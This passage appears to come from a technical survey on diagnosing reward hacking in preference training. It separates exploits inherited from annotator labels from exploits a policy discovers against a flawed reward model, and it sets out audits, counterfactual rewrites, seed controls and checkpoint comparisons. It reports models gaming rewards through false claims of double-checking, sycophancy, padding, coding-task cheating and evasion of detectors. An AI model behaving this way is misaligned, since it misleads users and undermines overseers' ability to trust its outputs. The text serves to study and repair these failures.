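Suppose the developer finds 400 pairs in which the two responses are about equally good but only one claims to have double-checked. That response wins 212 times, or 53%. With a sampling error of about 5 percentage points either way, the true rate could be as high as 58%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.32 reward points under the Bradley–Terry model. The labels therefore support a bonus of at most about a third of a point for the claim.

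A feature can be equally common in preferred and rejected responses even when annotators like it. In the helpfulness data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, about 8% of preferred responses and 8% of rejected ones contained lists. After RLHF, lists appeared in roughly half of the responses from policies trained on three of the five reward models, and from the policy trained on all five together. This looks like a discovered exploit because the original counts were equal, but it could also be inherited. If the responses with lists were slightly worse in other ways, annotators who liked lists would still have chosen them about half the time.

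An audit can also cover many behaviours at once. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes a method for predicting which behaviours DPO will amplify or suppress, using only the preference dataset, before training. The predictions matched what the model learned with an R² of 0.9.

### Scoring pairs that differ only in the feature

The next step is to measure how much the feature alone changes the reward model's score. This requires counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ only in the feature.

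Language models can write these versions, but they tend to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. Let $y_+$ be a response after a model has added the feature, and $y_{+-}$ the same text after the model has taken the feature out again. If the feature is worth $\tau$ points and the unintended edits are worth $e$, then

$$R(y_+) - R(y) = \tau + e, \qquad R(y_+) - R(y_{+-}) = \tau$$

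Both texts in the second comparison have been through the rewriter, so the effects of its edits cancel. This assumes that the edits have the same average effect in both directions and that this effect doesn't interact with the feature's.

In one check, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these reviews to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The score stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the opening vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. On several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was also much smaller when comparing two rewrites than when comparing average scores for long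 and short responses.

The investigator should run this test on ordinary responses and on responses from late in training, because Reber and colleagues note that adding a feature to responses that lack it can have a very different effect from removing it from those that have it. A large bonus on late responses and almost none on ordinary ones points to a discovered exploit. A bonus on ordinary responses could come from either kind of exploit, since an empty opener can fool a judge on any question, so the investigator has to compare the bonus with the audit. Even a bonus much larger than the labels support doesn't prove that the exploit was discovered, because reward models can amplify small biases in the labels, as they did with hedging.

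In the example, adding the claim to ordinary answers raises the score by 0.2 points, while removing it from late answers lowers the score by 1.6 points. A 1.6-point difference predicts that people will choose the version with the claim 83% of the time, a much higher rate than any in the labels. When the developer shows people the same late answers with and without the claim, they choose the version with it 49% of the time.

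Any edit normally moves the score somewhat, so *Compared to What?* (2026), which deals with counterfactual changes to prompts, uses harmless paraphrases as a baseline. If paraphrasing an answer typically moves its score by 0.1 points, the 0.2 on ordinary answers is weak evidence, but the 1.6 is not. The assumption that effects add is also least safe for late responses, where the error may depend on an unusual combination of features. For a behaviour as simple as the double-checking claim, the developer can avoid this problem by deleting the sentence by hand.

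A reward model's rate of disagreement with people can also be misleading. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their reward models chose flattering rewrites about as often as people did but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs. Two judges choosing by coin toss would disagree on half. Such disagreement shows that a reward model is unreliable, but the model is biased toward a feature only if it favors that feature more often than people do.

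A model trained with DPO has no separate reward model, but the same pairs can test its implicit reward. Moya and colleagues measure a policy's reliance on spurious features by averaging the squared difference in implicit reward between the two responses across tied pairs. Squaring discards the direction, so an investigator who knows which response has the feature should keep the sign. Implicit reward alone can't separate inheritance from drift, because it is high for any response that has gained probability. Training an ordinary reward model on the same pairs helps. If that model doesn't favor the feature, drift becomes more likely.

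### Changing the labels and retraining

After observing the data and the reward model, the investigator can change the labels to test whether they affect the behaviour. If the behaviour is inherited, reversing the labels should reverse it, as happened with OLMo 3's sycophancy.

Reversing every label can't rule out drift, though. In the one-word example from Razin and colleagues' theory, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes". Reversing that label would lower it, even though "Yes" appears in neither response. A narrower test, which reverses or balances only the pairs in which just one response has the feature, separates the two causes better. An inherited behaviour should then weaken or reverse. Drift of the kind that reduced refusals should mostly remain, because it came from pairs in which both responses refused. However, the narrower test would probably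 have missed the sycophancy in OLMo 3, where few pairs showed any overt difference in agreement.

Retraining also produces a new reward model, which may lack a chance error of the old one. The behaviour could then disappear whatever the labels were. The investigator therefore needs control runs that keep the original labels and change only the random seed. In the example, the developer trains three new reward models and policies each way:

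| Labels on the 400 pairs | Answers with the claim, in three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 38, 1 |
| Reversed | 0.4, 29, 0.7 |

The seed makes far more difference than the labels, which suggests a discovered exploit. With only one run of each kind, the developer might have compared 38% with 0.4% and wrongly attributed the difference to the annotators.

Adding pairs that penalize the feature is useful for repair, but it is a poor test of whether an exploit was inherited or discovered, because new pairs can suppress a behaviour whatever its source. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected responses to include a bias such as vagueness, then trained reward models to prefer the original chosen response. The models' disagreement with people over vague answers fell by 22.8 points, even though the original labels would not have predicted that the models would favour vague answers.

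### Comparing checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints shows which stage of training introduced a behaviour. Blank and colleagues could concentrate on OLMo 3's preference pairs because sycophancy had jumped during DPO and stayed level during the later reinforcement learning. If a behaviour first appears in supervised fine-tuning, none of the three explanations fits, and the investigator should look at the examples the model imitated.

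Within a training stage, an inherited bias toward something common should grow from the first steps, while a discovered exploit often stays rare and then suddenly becomes common. But a sudden rise is weaker evidence of discovery than it looks, because a behaviour with a constant advantage can produce one too. If the odds of a behaviour double every 100 steps, it takes about 1,330 steps to go from one response in a million to 1%, and only another 660 to reach 50%. Plotting the log-odds avoids this problem because constant growth appears as a straight line.

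At three equally spaced PPO checkpoints, a claim to have double-checked appears in 0.3%, 2% and 40% of the example model's answers. From the starting rate of 0.2%, the log-odds rise by 0.4, then 1.9, then 3.5. This acceleration fits the earlier finding that the claim raises the reward more on late answers than on ordinary ones. It could also occur simply because training has more chances to reinforce a behaviour as it becomes more common.

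Runs also differ by chance. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied models that learn to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. The initial rate of cheating did not by itself determine when cheating became dominant, and the timing varied substantially between repeated runs, so an early or late onset in a single run is weak evidence of an exploit's origin.

When runs use different settings, the investigator should compare them at equal KL divergence, since the same number of training steps can move policies by very different amounts. But a small divergence doesn't rule out an exploit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with hardly any effect on the overall KL penalty.

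Some newer detectors examine a model's internal representations instead. The survey describes the Cluster Separation Index, which flags responses whose representations lie far from the reward model's usual range. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses another detector, MOP, to decide when to stop training. On Llama 2 7B, stopping this way gave better results than a KL penalty with the same standard reward model. These methods can show when over-optimization begins, but they don't identify its source. They probably work best on strange outputs and may never flag a policy that merely writes more lists. The survey also warns that a detector becomes less reliable once developers use it to steer training, because the policy is then under pressure to evade it.

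### Training offline on the same pairs

If annotators' labels contain the bias, a policy should be able to learn it without a live reward model. To test this, the investigator can train the same starting model with DPO on the original pairs and look for the behaviour. Only an inherited exploit should appear. In the example, the double-checking claim stays at 0.3% after DPO, which is another sign that the policy discovered it.

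The pairs must have the original annotators' labels. If the suspect reward model ranked the pairs, the labels contain its errors, and DPO can learn a discovered exploit from them. A weak result can also come from too little training or because the behaviour is rare in the pairs, as bold text was in Zhang and colleagues' offline run.

A behaviour that appears with DPO but not with PPO on the same pairs may be drift. To check, the investigator can remove the pairs whose two responses have the most similar representations in the model, as Razin and colleagues did, or penalize divergence on newly sampled responses, as Song and colleagues did. Either change should reduce drift. Removing similar pairs is the better test, because a stronger penalty can also weaken an inherited bias.

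### Rescoring with other reward models

Comparing several reward models can help show whether an error comes from the data, the underlying language model or one particular training run. The investigator takes responses from late in policy training, with and without the feature, and measures how much extra reward each reward model gives for the feature. Only score differences between responses to the same prompt can be compared across reward models.

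The first test is whether reward models trained on other data give the feature the same bonus. If they do, the cause may be a bias common to many datasets or a shared base model (the language model from which developers build the reward model), or the feature may really be good. If the bonus disappears, the original data may be at fault, but retraining would also remove a local flaw. Scoring with reward models that share the original data and base model but have a different random seed helps distinguish these explanations. The developer in the example can reuse the three reward models from the control runs.

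| Scorer | Bonus for the claim on late answers (points) |
|---|---|
| Original reward model | 1.6 |
| Other data, same base model | 0.2 |
| Same data, other base model | 0.1 |
| Same data and base model, three new seeds | 0.2, 1.3, 0.1 |

The bonus disappears with two of the three new seeds and remains with the third, which was used in the run where the claim reached 38%. The flaw therefore arises by chance during training, though this data and base model make it fairly likely.

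An exploit can be inherited from the data even when reward models trained with different seeds disagree about it. In the grid worlds of Chen and colleagues, the misleading pattern was in the recordings, but whether a reward model learned to rely on it varied with the random seed. The data audit is therefore still needed. If it finds a real preference for the exploited feature in the labels and the seeds disagree, that suggests an inherited bias that reward models learn unreliably.

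Agreement between reward models can also mislead, because they may share errors from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

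The team then trained its own reward models on identical pairs. The gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed early in training and then stopped closing, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove it. Even that many pairs did not close the gap between Qwen-based models and the others. These results cover words about achievement and relationships, so other biases may fade faster or slower. They do show that two reward models can agree because of what they learned before seeing any preferences. An error they share for this reason isn't inherited in the sense used here, because counting the labels would not predict it.

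An independent scorer should therefore differ from the original reward model in both data and base model, and preferably not share a base model with the policy either. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model, whatever preference data they trained on. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with PaLM 2, which was not trained on those preferences. PaLM 2's judgments revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's.

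Training also favors some responses that the original reward model scores highly only by chance, so other models will tend to score the same responses lower even if the feature is harmless. Eisenstein and colleagues found that in best-of-$n$ sampling, every reward model rated its own picks more highly than the other models did. Comparing late responses that have the feature with late responses that lack it corrects for this selection effect, because training has selected both in the same way.

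### Sampling instead of training

Best-of-$n$ sampling from the reference policy applies the same reward model without training. The divergence from the reference is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.2 for $n = 64$, so the reward model scores only text that the reference would plausibly produce. An inherited bias toward a common feature should show up even at small $n$, while a discovered exploit may appear only at large $n$ or not at all.

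The result depends on whether the samples contain the behaviour. A feature found in 8% of responses will appear at least once among 16 samples 74% of the time. The double-checking claim, found in 0.2% of responses, appears in only 12% of batches of 64. If the reward model always scored a sample with the claim highest, 12% of the selected answers would contain it. Only 0.3% do in the example, so when the claim was available, the reward model usually scored another sample higher. The claim raises the reward only after training has changed the rest of the answer.

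If a behaviour occurs about once in a million samples, a set of 64 will almost never contain it, so its absence is not evidence about the reward model. The investigator can instead insert the behaviour into some of the samples by hand and check whether the reward model picks them. For a model trained with DPO, a reward model trained on the same pairs can score the samples. It should select an inherited behaviour but may not select one that arose from drift.

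The double-checking claim is therefore a discovered exploit. The developer should label some of the late answers and retrain the reward model on them. Relabeling the original 400 pairs would probably change little.

### Signals spread across the whole dataset

Data attribution starts from the behaviour instead of a feature. The investigator estimates how much each training example contributed to the behaviour, removes or changes the examples with the highest estimates, and retrains. If this reduces the behaviour more than doing the same to random examples, the selected examples helped to cause it.

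The method worked well on an earlier open model. During DPO, OLMo 2 7B became more willing to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced this to particular preference pairs. It compared the difference in the model's activations between its responses before and after DPO with the difference between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. Pairs for which the two differences point the same way get high scores.

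In the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen response complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs cut harmful responses by 63%, and swapping their labels instead cut them by 78%. Excluding data from the four most problematic of the 20 models that wrote the responses cut harmful responses by 84%. These reductions are strong evidence that the behaviour was inherited. Ranking the whole dataset took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 128 hours for a gradient-based method.

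The same approach failed on OLMo 3's sycophancy, where every preference pair seemed to contribute a little. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found a similar problem in supervised fine-tuning. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and tried to remove habits such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these habits, removing the top-scoring 10% of examples worked no better than removing a random 10%. Refusing harmful requests was the clear exception. Deleting all the bold markers from the training text did not reduce the share of answers with bold.

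Rosser and Lee's methods did work in a test with known bad data. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice into harmless data, and a model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A language model that read the examples found nearly all the bad ones, and removing them brought the rate to zero. Rosser and Lee think that many of the other habits already existed in the model and that any training as an assistant brings them out. Training on coding problems alone produced versions of most of these habits, which supports their view. They used a low-compute form of fine-tuning on 1% of the original data, so full training may give different results.

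If filtering the preference data doesn't remove a behaviour, that doesn't show the behaviour was discovered. The signal may be spread across too many examples for the filter to remove, or the behaviour may come from the base model. Replacing the whole data source, for example by having different models write the responses, is more informative. Investigators can also trace general concepts, though they have to know which concept to trace. *Concept Influence* (2026) attributes behaviour to directions in a model's activations that represent a concept, instead of to individual test examples. It shows that simple probes approximate this method and can run 20 times faster.

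### Features nobody thought to measure

The audit and the counterfactual pairs both require a named feature, and software can suggest candidates. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for a reward model's choices, tests them on altered responses and groups those that pass. It identified six possible biases from 50 pairs scored by one reward model. Training on pairs designed to counter such biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias.

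Goodfire's method can also work without a named behaviour. It matches changes in a model's responses to ordinary prompts with differences in the training pairs, then looks for clusters. On OLMo 2, the clusters included formatting changes, wordier greetings and more compliance with harmful requests. The researchers don't claim that this approach alone would have found the link with formatting instructions. A simple addition is to read responses from late in training that independent reward models score poorly, which can reveal behaviours nobody would have thought to list.

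### Behaviours with both origins

Some behaviours are partly inherited and partly discovered. If the labels mildly favour long answers, a policy can learn to write longer ones until it reaches lengths at which the reward model makes errors that don't come from the labels. Both balancing the labels and improving the reward model would then help.

In such cases, measuring how much each change helps is more useful than classifying the exploit as either inherited or discovered. Suppose a behaviour appears in 40% of responses. Averaged over several runs, balancing the labels reduces it to 15%, adding late responses to the reward model's training data reduces it to 20%, and doing both reduces it to 2%. The separate reductions of 25 and 20 points add up to more than the combined reduction of 38 points. They overlap because the bias in the labels leads the policy towards responses where it finds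 the reward model's other errors, so removing either the bias or those errors interrupts the process.

### The tests side by side

| Test | Inherited exploit | Discovered exploit | Offline drift | Main trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit pairs of equal quality | Feature wins more than half | No clear lead, or too few cases | No lead needed | Signal too thin to count |
| Score pairs that differ only in the feature | Bonus on ordinary responses | Bonus beyond what labels support, often largest on late responses | High implicit reward; a separate reward model may not agree | Rewrites change other things |
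| Reverse labels where the feature differs | Weakens or reverses | Depends more on the seed | Mostly remains | No control runs |
| Compare checkpoints | Grows early if common | Often rare, then takes over | Appears during offline training | Rare inherited habits also rise late |
| Train offline on the same pairs | Appears | Absent | Appears, but not online | Too little training |
| Rescore with other reward models | Seeds mostly agree; other data may not | Seeds disagree | Little or no bonus | Shared base model |
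| Best-of-$n$ from the reference | Rises at small $n$ | Absent, or only at large $n$ | Usually absent | Behaviour too rare to sample |

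## Which class dominates in each kind of training

The exploit that wins under ideal training can be one that an actual run never finds. Suppose a policy can answer a prompt in three ways. Plain and padded answers are both common, and annotators favored padding, so the reward model gives it an extra point. The third kind of answer is a worthless string that appears in no preference pair but happens to score 6. Padding is then an inherited exploit and the string a discovered one. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the shares are:

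| | Plain | Padded | Worthless string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Reference policy | 70% | 30% | one in a million |
| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 46% | 54% | 0.03% |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ | 23% | 72% | 5% |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.3$ | 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

The string overtakes padding once $\beta$ falls below the gap between their rewards divided by the log of the ratio of their starting probabilities:

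$$\beta < \frac{6-1}{\log(0.3/10^{-6})} \approx 0.40$$

Rarity gives little protection against an exploit, because the reward advantage a string needs to win grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. A string with a starting probability of one in a trillion would still overtake padding once $\beta$ fell to about 0.19. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for $\beta$. At 0.1, even a string that started at one in $10^{22}$ would win. Theorems about optimal policies therefore predict that discovered exploits dominate at ordinary settings if the reward model badly overrates at least one string.

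A less common exploit can also do more total harm. If each padded answer lowers true quality by 0.1 points and each string lowers it by 3, then at $\beta = 0.5$ the string does nearly four times as much damage as the extra padding, although padding is about 14 times as common.

### What a finite run can find

The policy has to produce the string before the reward model can score it. In 100,000 draws from the reference policy, the string has a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once, and it takes about 690,000 draws to reach an even chance. Padding appears in three draws out of ten, so the policy starts learning to pad from the first batch. Learning to pad makes the string less likely. Once the policy has learned the full reward for padding at $\beta = 0.3$, but still treats the string like a plain answer, the string's probability is about one in nine million.

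So the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.3$ puts nearly all its probability on the string, while most runs of this length would end in padding. A proof that the optimum favors the string is therefore compatible with an experiment that finds padding. Trained policies seem to be far from optimal. An optimal policy's probabilities, relative to the reference policy's, reproduce the reward, so it should be able to rank its own responses. Tang and colleagues found that none of their policies, online or offline, did this significantly better than chance.

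Kim and colleagues cite proofs that no method can avoid having to search in the worst case. When the best response is rare, the number of samples a learner needs is roughly the response's target probability divided by its starting probability, which is nearly a million here.

The worst case assumes that responses are unrelated, but a language model's responses share habits. Suppose the string consists of six independent habits, each found in 10% of responses, so that all six occur together once in a million. If the reward model gives one point per habit, the full string still scores 6, but nearly half of ordinary responses contain at least one rewarded habit. The policy can therefore learn each habit separately, without first finding the complete string by chance. At the optimum for $\beta = 0.3$, each habit appears in 76% of responses and all six appear together in 19%. If the reward model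 overrates only the full combination, the search takes as long as before.

Kim and colleagues measure coverage by comparing how much the features of responses vary under two policies, instead of comparing the probabilities of single responses. Their measure is never larger than the highest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a single response, and it can be far smaller. An exploit that a policy can reach in small steps is more likely to have left traces in the preference pairs, because its parts are fairly common. The exploits that are easiest to discover may therefore be the closest to inherited ones.

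### The same pairs, with stored and fresh responses

Tang and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison of offline and online training. They used a gold model with 11 billion parameters to relabel four datasets: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and votes from Chatbot Arena. Offline policies trained directly on the relabeled pairs. For online training, a preference model (which compares two responses instead of scoring each one alone) was trained on the same pairs and then compared the policy's new responses. The policies and preference models had 770 million parameters, and all training used the same IPO loss.

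Quality rose and then fell in both online and offline training, much as Gao and colleagues had found with PPO. At the same KL divergence, online policies generally won more comparisons against a fixed baseline, and their best results were better than the best offline results on all four datasets. The gap was wide for summaries and helpfulness and narrower for the other two. The tuning favored offline training, because the researchers tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for it but did not tune the online settings.

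They then tested five explanations for the gap:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses cover more possibilities | Save all the data from an online run, shuffle it and train offline on it | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The stored responses are too poor | Have the final online policy write both responses in every pair | Slightly better than the starting model |
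| Offline policies are inaccurate judges of pairs | Compare accuracy on the pairs with win rate | Online policies judged the pairs worse and wrote better |
| The contrastive loss causes the problem | Imitate the chosen response instead | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Offline training on the saved data in its original order reproduces the online run, so shuffling changes only when the policy sees each pair. Only heavy shuffling did harm. However, the case against coverage is weaker than the table suggests. With the imitation loss, shuffled data did about as well as online training, and with larger policies, shuffled data came closer to online training on two of the three tasks.

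Offline training did improve when the starting policy generated at least one response in each pair. This makes the data resemble the first batches of an online run.

Annotators' biases can't explain the gap. The gold model may have learned some of them from the original human labels, but it would then score them as quality in both kinds of policy. Drift is a more plausible explanation. The chosen responses became less likely in every run, and their probability fell most steeply in the offline runs. Offline policies may also be worse than a preference model at separating quality from spurious features, so they would learn more of the same correlations.

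These results do not show that online training avoids discovered exploits. The online policies got worse when training continued, and the preference model became less accurate on their responses as those responses moved away from the pairs it was trained on. The experiment measured win rates and did not record which behaviours caused the decline. Online training was better at equal KL, which means between policies that had moved equally far, so a developer who keeps training online can still end up with a worse model than one who stops an offline run early.

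### Why a reward model might help

The online advantage is puzzling, because a reward model trained on the same pairs has no extra information about what people prefer. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, turn this puzzle into a theorem. If policies and reward models can represent the same set of rewards, and training finds the exact optimum, then online and offline training lead to the same policies, whatever responses the pairs cover. (With a reference policy, the proof also needs the unrestricted optimum to be among the policies that the model can represent.)

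Their experiments disagree with the theorem. They used the DPO loss throughout, with Pythia models and the Reddit summaries. For the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the top and bottom ones. GPT-4o compared the results with summaries written by people:

| Training | Win rate, 1.4B model (%) | Win rate, 2.8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
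| Starting model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

A second pass of offline training brought the smaller model to only 52.2%, so extra training steps don't explain the difference. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO added half a point, which is evidence against the idea that fresh samples help by making the optimization easier.

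Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from few pairs, and online training searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while offline training has to search among all policies. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy.

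The proposal also predicts that online training won't help when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. For two-word summaries, online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another test, the true reward was word overlap with a human-written summary that the models never saw. A perfect judge would need to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online DPO brought no gain in this test (0.352 against 0.354). These results fit the theory, but both tasks also changed the source of the labels, and two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve.

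If the theory is right, inherited biases should appear early in online training, though the paper does not draw this conclusion. Preferences for length and formatting are simple rules too, so a reward model that learns simple rules quickly will learn these biases from the labels just as quickly. Online training will then find policies that are optimal for them. The theory is less informative about discovered exploits, some of which, such as opening with "Solution", are also very simple.

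In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) measured how much of the advantage comes from the reward model alone. They trained Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue data, which a gold model had relabeled. A separate reward model estimated the gold model's preferences more accurately than a DPO policy's implicit reward did, although both started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same pairs.

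They then gave offline training access to those estimates. Their method, DP3O, replaces the label "chosen" with a probability,

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $\hat p$ is the reward model's estimate that the chosen response is better. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and an estimate of 70%, the policy trains toward a preference of 85% instead of 100%. The method generates no new responses.

The average win rate was 63.3% for DPO, 68.0% for DP3O and 72.7% for three rounds of iterative DPO. Using a separate reward model therefore closed half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. The paper describes DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, which is generous given the difference of nearly five points, but it also says that the reward model doesn't explain all of the improvement. Fresh responses presumably account for much of the rest.

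Noisy labels reversed the order. The researchers flipped preferences at random, with a probability of 45%, so that an 80% preference became a 53% one. These are the average win rates:

| Method | Clean labels (%) | 30% flipped (%) | 45% flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 |
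| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

With the noisiest labels, each round made the policy worse, and the final policy won only 17% of comparisons against its starting point. Random flips favour no particular behaviour, so counting the labels would not predict what the reward model overrated. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses per prompt and trained on the pair the reward model scored furthest apart, which also tends to select the reward model's largest mistakes. The result looks like discovered exploitation, although Zhang, Zhou and Cai don't report what the bad responses contained. Few developers would train on labels this noisy, but the experiment shows that online training depends much more than offline training on an accurate reward model.

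### Coverage that improves during training

Kim and colleagues explain the online advantage differently. Better policies write better responses more often, so the learner gets more information about the responses that matter from the labels on the next batch. Offline training lacks this benefit because its responses always come from the same source.

For log-linear policies, they prove that the difference can be large. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting policy covers the target, $R$ how far away the target may be, and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable error. Leaving out constants and the dependence on the number of features, the numbers of labeled pairs required are

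$$n_{\text{offline}} \sim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{online}} \sim \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, offline training needs about 100,000 pairs and online training about 3,400. Poor coverage increases the number of pairs both methods need at the start, but only in offline training does it also increase the number needed for each further gain in precision.

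The proof assumes that the labels on fresh responses follow the true preferences. Kim and colleagues note that if the labels come from another source, the policy converges to that source's preferences. Their theorem therefore doesn't directly explain Tang and colleagues' result, since the preference model in that experiment could add no new information. With a flawed reward model, the same mechanism would lead a policy to the flaws faster.

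The reference policy also matters. When each round measures divergence from the previous round's policy, the shift toward high-reward responses accumulates. In the three-response example at $\beta = 1$, the string's share would be 0.03% after one round, 5% after two and 91% after three, if the policy sampled enough to find it. If every round measured divergence from the original model instead, the share would stay at 0.03%.

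Kim and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fixed reward model. Online DPO, anchored to the original model, improved on AlpacaEval 2 in each of three rounds (39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%, adjusted for length), while three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%. REBEL, which is anchored to the previous policy, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. This decline of 0.9 points is weak support for the prediction, especially because the penalty in REBEL also changed between rounds.

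### Strict offline training before online training

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that cautious offline training makes later online training less safe, even though the policy begins close to text that the reward model knows. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of $\beta$, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to the reference. They then trained each version online on grade-school math problems, with the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and checked how many answers were right.

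They measure damage as the gap between the growth of the reward and the growth of accuracy, each divided by its starting value, and sum this gap over the run wherever it is positive. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, rising with $\beta$. They argue that strict training makes a policy's responses less varied, that the reward models disagree more about such responses, and that online training exploits the disagreement.

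The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Three settings will fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The strength of the online penalty also depended on $\beta$, so the runs differed in both stages of training.

The proposed mechanism is also missing, since the three policies had nearly identical entropy (a measure of how varied their outputs are) before online training, between about 0.81 and 0.82. The paper states that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but the formula derived in its proof has entropy rising. Neither holds in general. In the three-response example, entropy rises from 0.10 at $\beta = 0.3$ to 0.73 at $\beta = 0.5$, then falls toward the reference policy's 0.61 as $\beta$ grows further.

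The damage measure has a more serious flaw. The gap was negative for most of every run, which means accuracy had grown more than the reward, although Sahoo and colleagues read it the other way. In the least strict run it reached about −3 million, most likely because the first check found no correct answers and the formula divided later accuracy by a tiny constant meant to prevent division by zero. An accuracy of 36% divided by that constant, about $1.2\times10^{-7}$, is 3 million. From then on, a single right answer would make the gap hugely negative, and the total would count it as zero. The low figure of 31.1 may therefore reflect the arithmetic more than the training.

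The worry is still reasonable, because staying close to a reference policy during offline training doesn't correct the reward model used afterward. Testing whether a stricter offline constraint makes the problem worse would require the same online penalty for every checkpoint, several random seeds and a measure that doesn't depend on the first batch.

### Verdicts by regime

| Training | What probably dominates | Strength of the evidence |
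|---|---|---|
| Offline | Inherited exploits and drift | Strong that there is no live search for exploits; weak on which of the two does more harm |
| Short online | Inherited exploits | Fairly strong |
| Long online, fixed reward model | Discovered exploits, at least in the worst failures | Moderate |
| Iterative, fresh labels each round | Inherited exploits | Moderate that discovered ones shrink; weak on what remains |
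| Iterative, fixed reward model | The same as long online training | Moderate |
| Offline, then online | Inherited exploits at first, discovered ones later | Weak |

In offline training, it is unclear whether inherited exploits or drift dominates, because nobody seems to have measured both in one run. The rise in OLMo 3's sycophancy was a large inherited effect. Song and colleagues gained 4 to 6 points on the Reddit summaries by constraining drift, which suggests that drift can do real harm too. Drift probably matters more in long runs with a loose constraint, while inherited biases probably matter more when one kind of author wrote most of the chosen responses.

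The best evidence that inherited exploits dominate short online runs is that longer responses accounted for nearly all of PPO's reward gain on WebGPT, and that online training amplified lists and bold text. The main exception is an error that a policy can trigger with hardly any search, such as a judge's acceptance of empty openers.

In longer runs, the policy has more time to find the reward model's rare errors, and each success makes the next more likely. Gao and colleagues saw quality collapse even though a gold model had supplied every label, so annotators' biases weren't responsible. Fu and colleagues' policy ended up writing ornate nonsense, but many responses from Bukharin and colleagues' over-trained policy were still good. Discovered exploits probably cause the most spectacular failures, while inherited ones may still be more common. When discovered exploits begin to matter more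 depends on how rare the errors are and whether the policy can approach them gradually, so it doesn't happen at a fixed number of steps.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, over-optimization shrank when iterative training used fresh labels. Human annotators would repeat their own biases in each round, so those biases should account for a growing share of the remaining exploits. The experiments did not measure this, because their labels came from a gold model. If the reward model never changes, additional rounds only give the policy more chances to find the reward model's errors.

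When online training follows offline training on the same pairs, a bias in those pairs affects the policy twice. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$ in both stages, padding rises from 30% to 54% offline and then to 76% online. The string stays near 0.01% because the offline stage gives the policy no information about it. OLMo 3's sycophancy was almost unchanged after a later stage of reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that inherited behaviour persists, though the reward in that stage came from checkable tasks. Swamy and colleagues' smaller model gained nearly ten points from a round of online DPO after offline DPO, so this order of training can work. Their experiment used only one online round, which is too short to show whether discovered exploits would eventually have become dominant.
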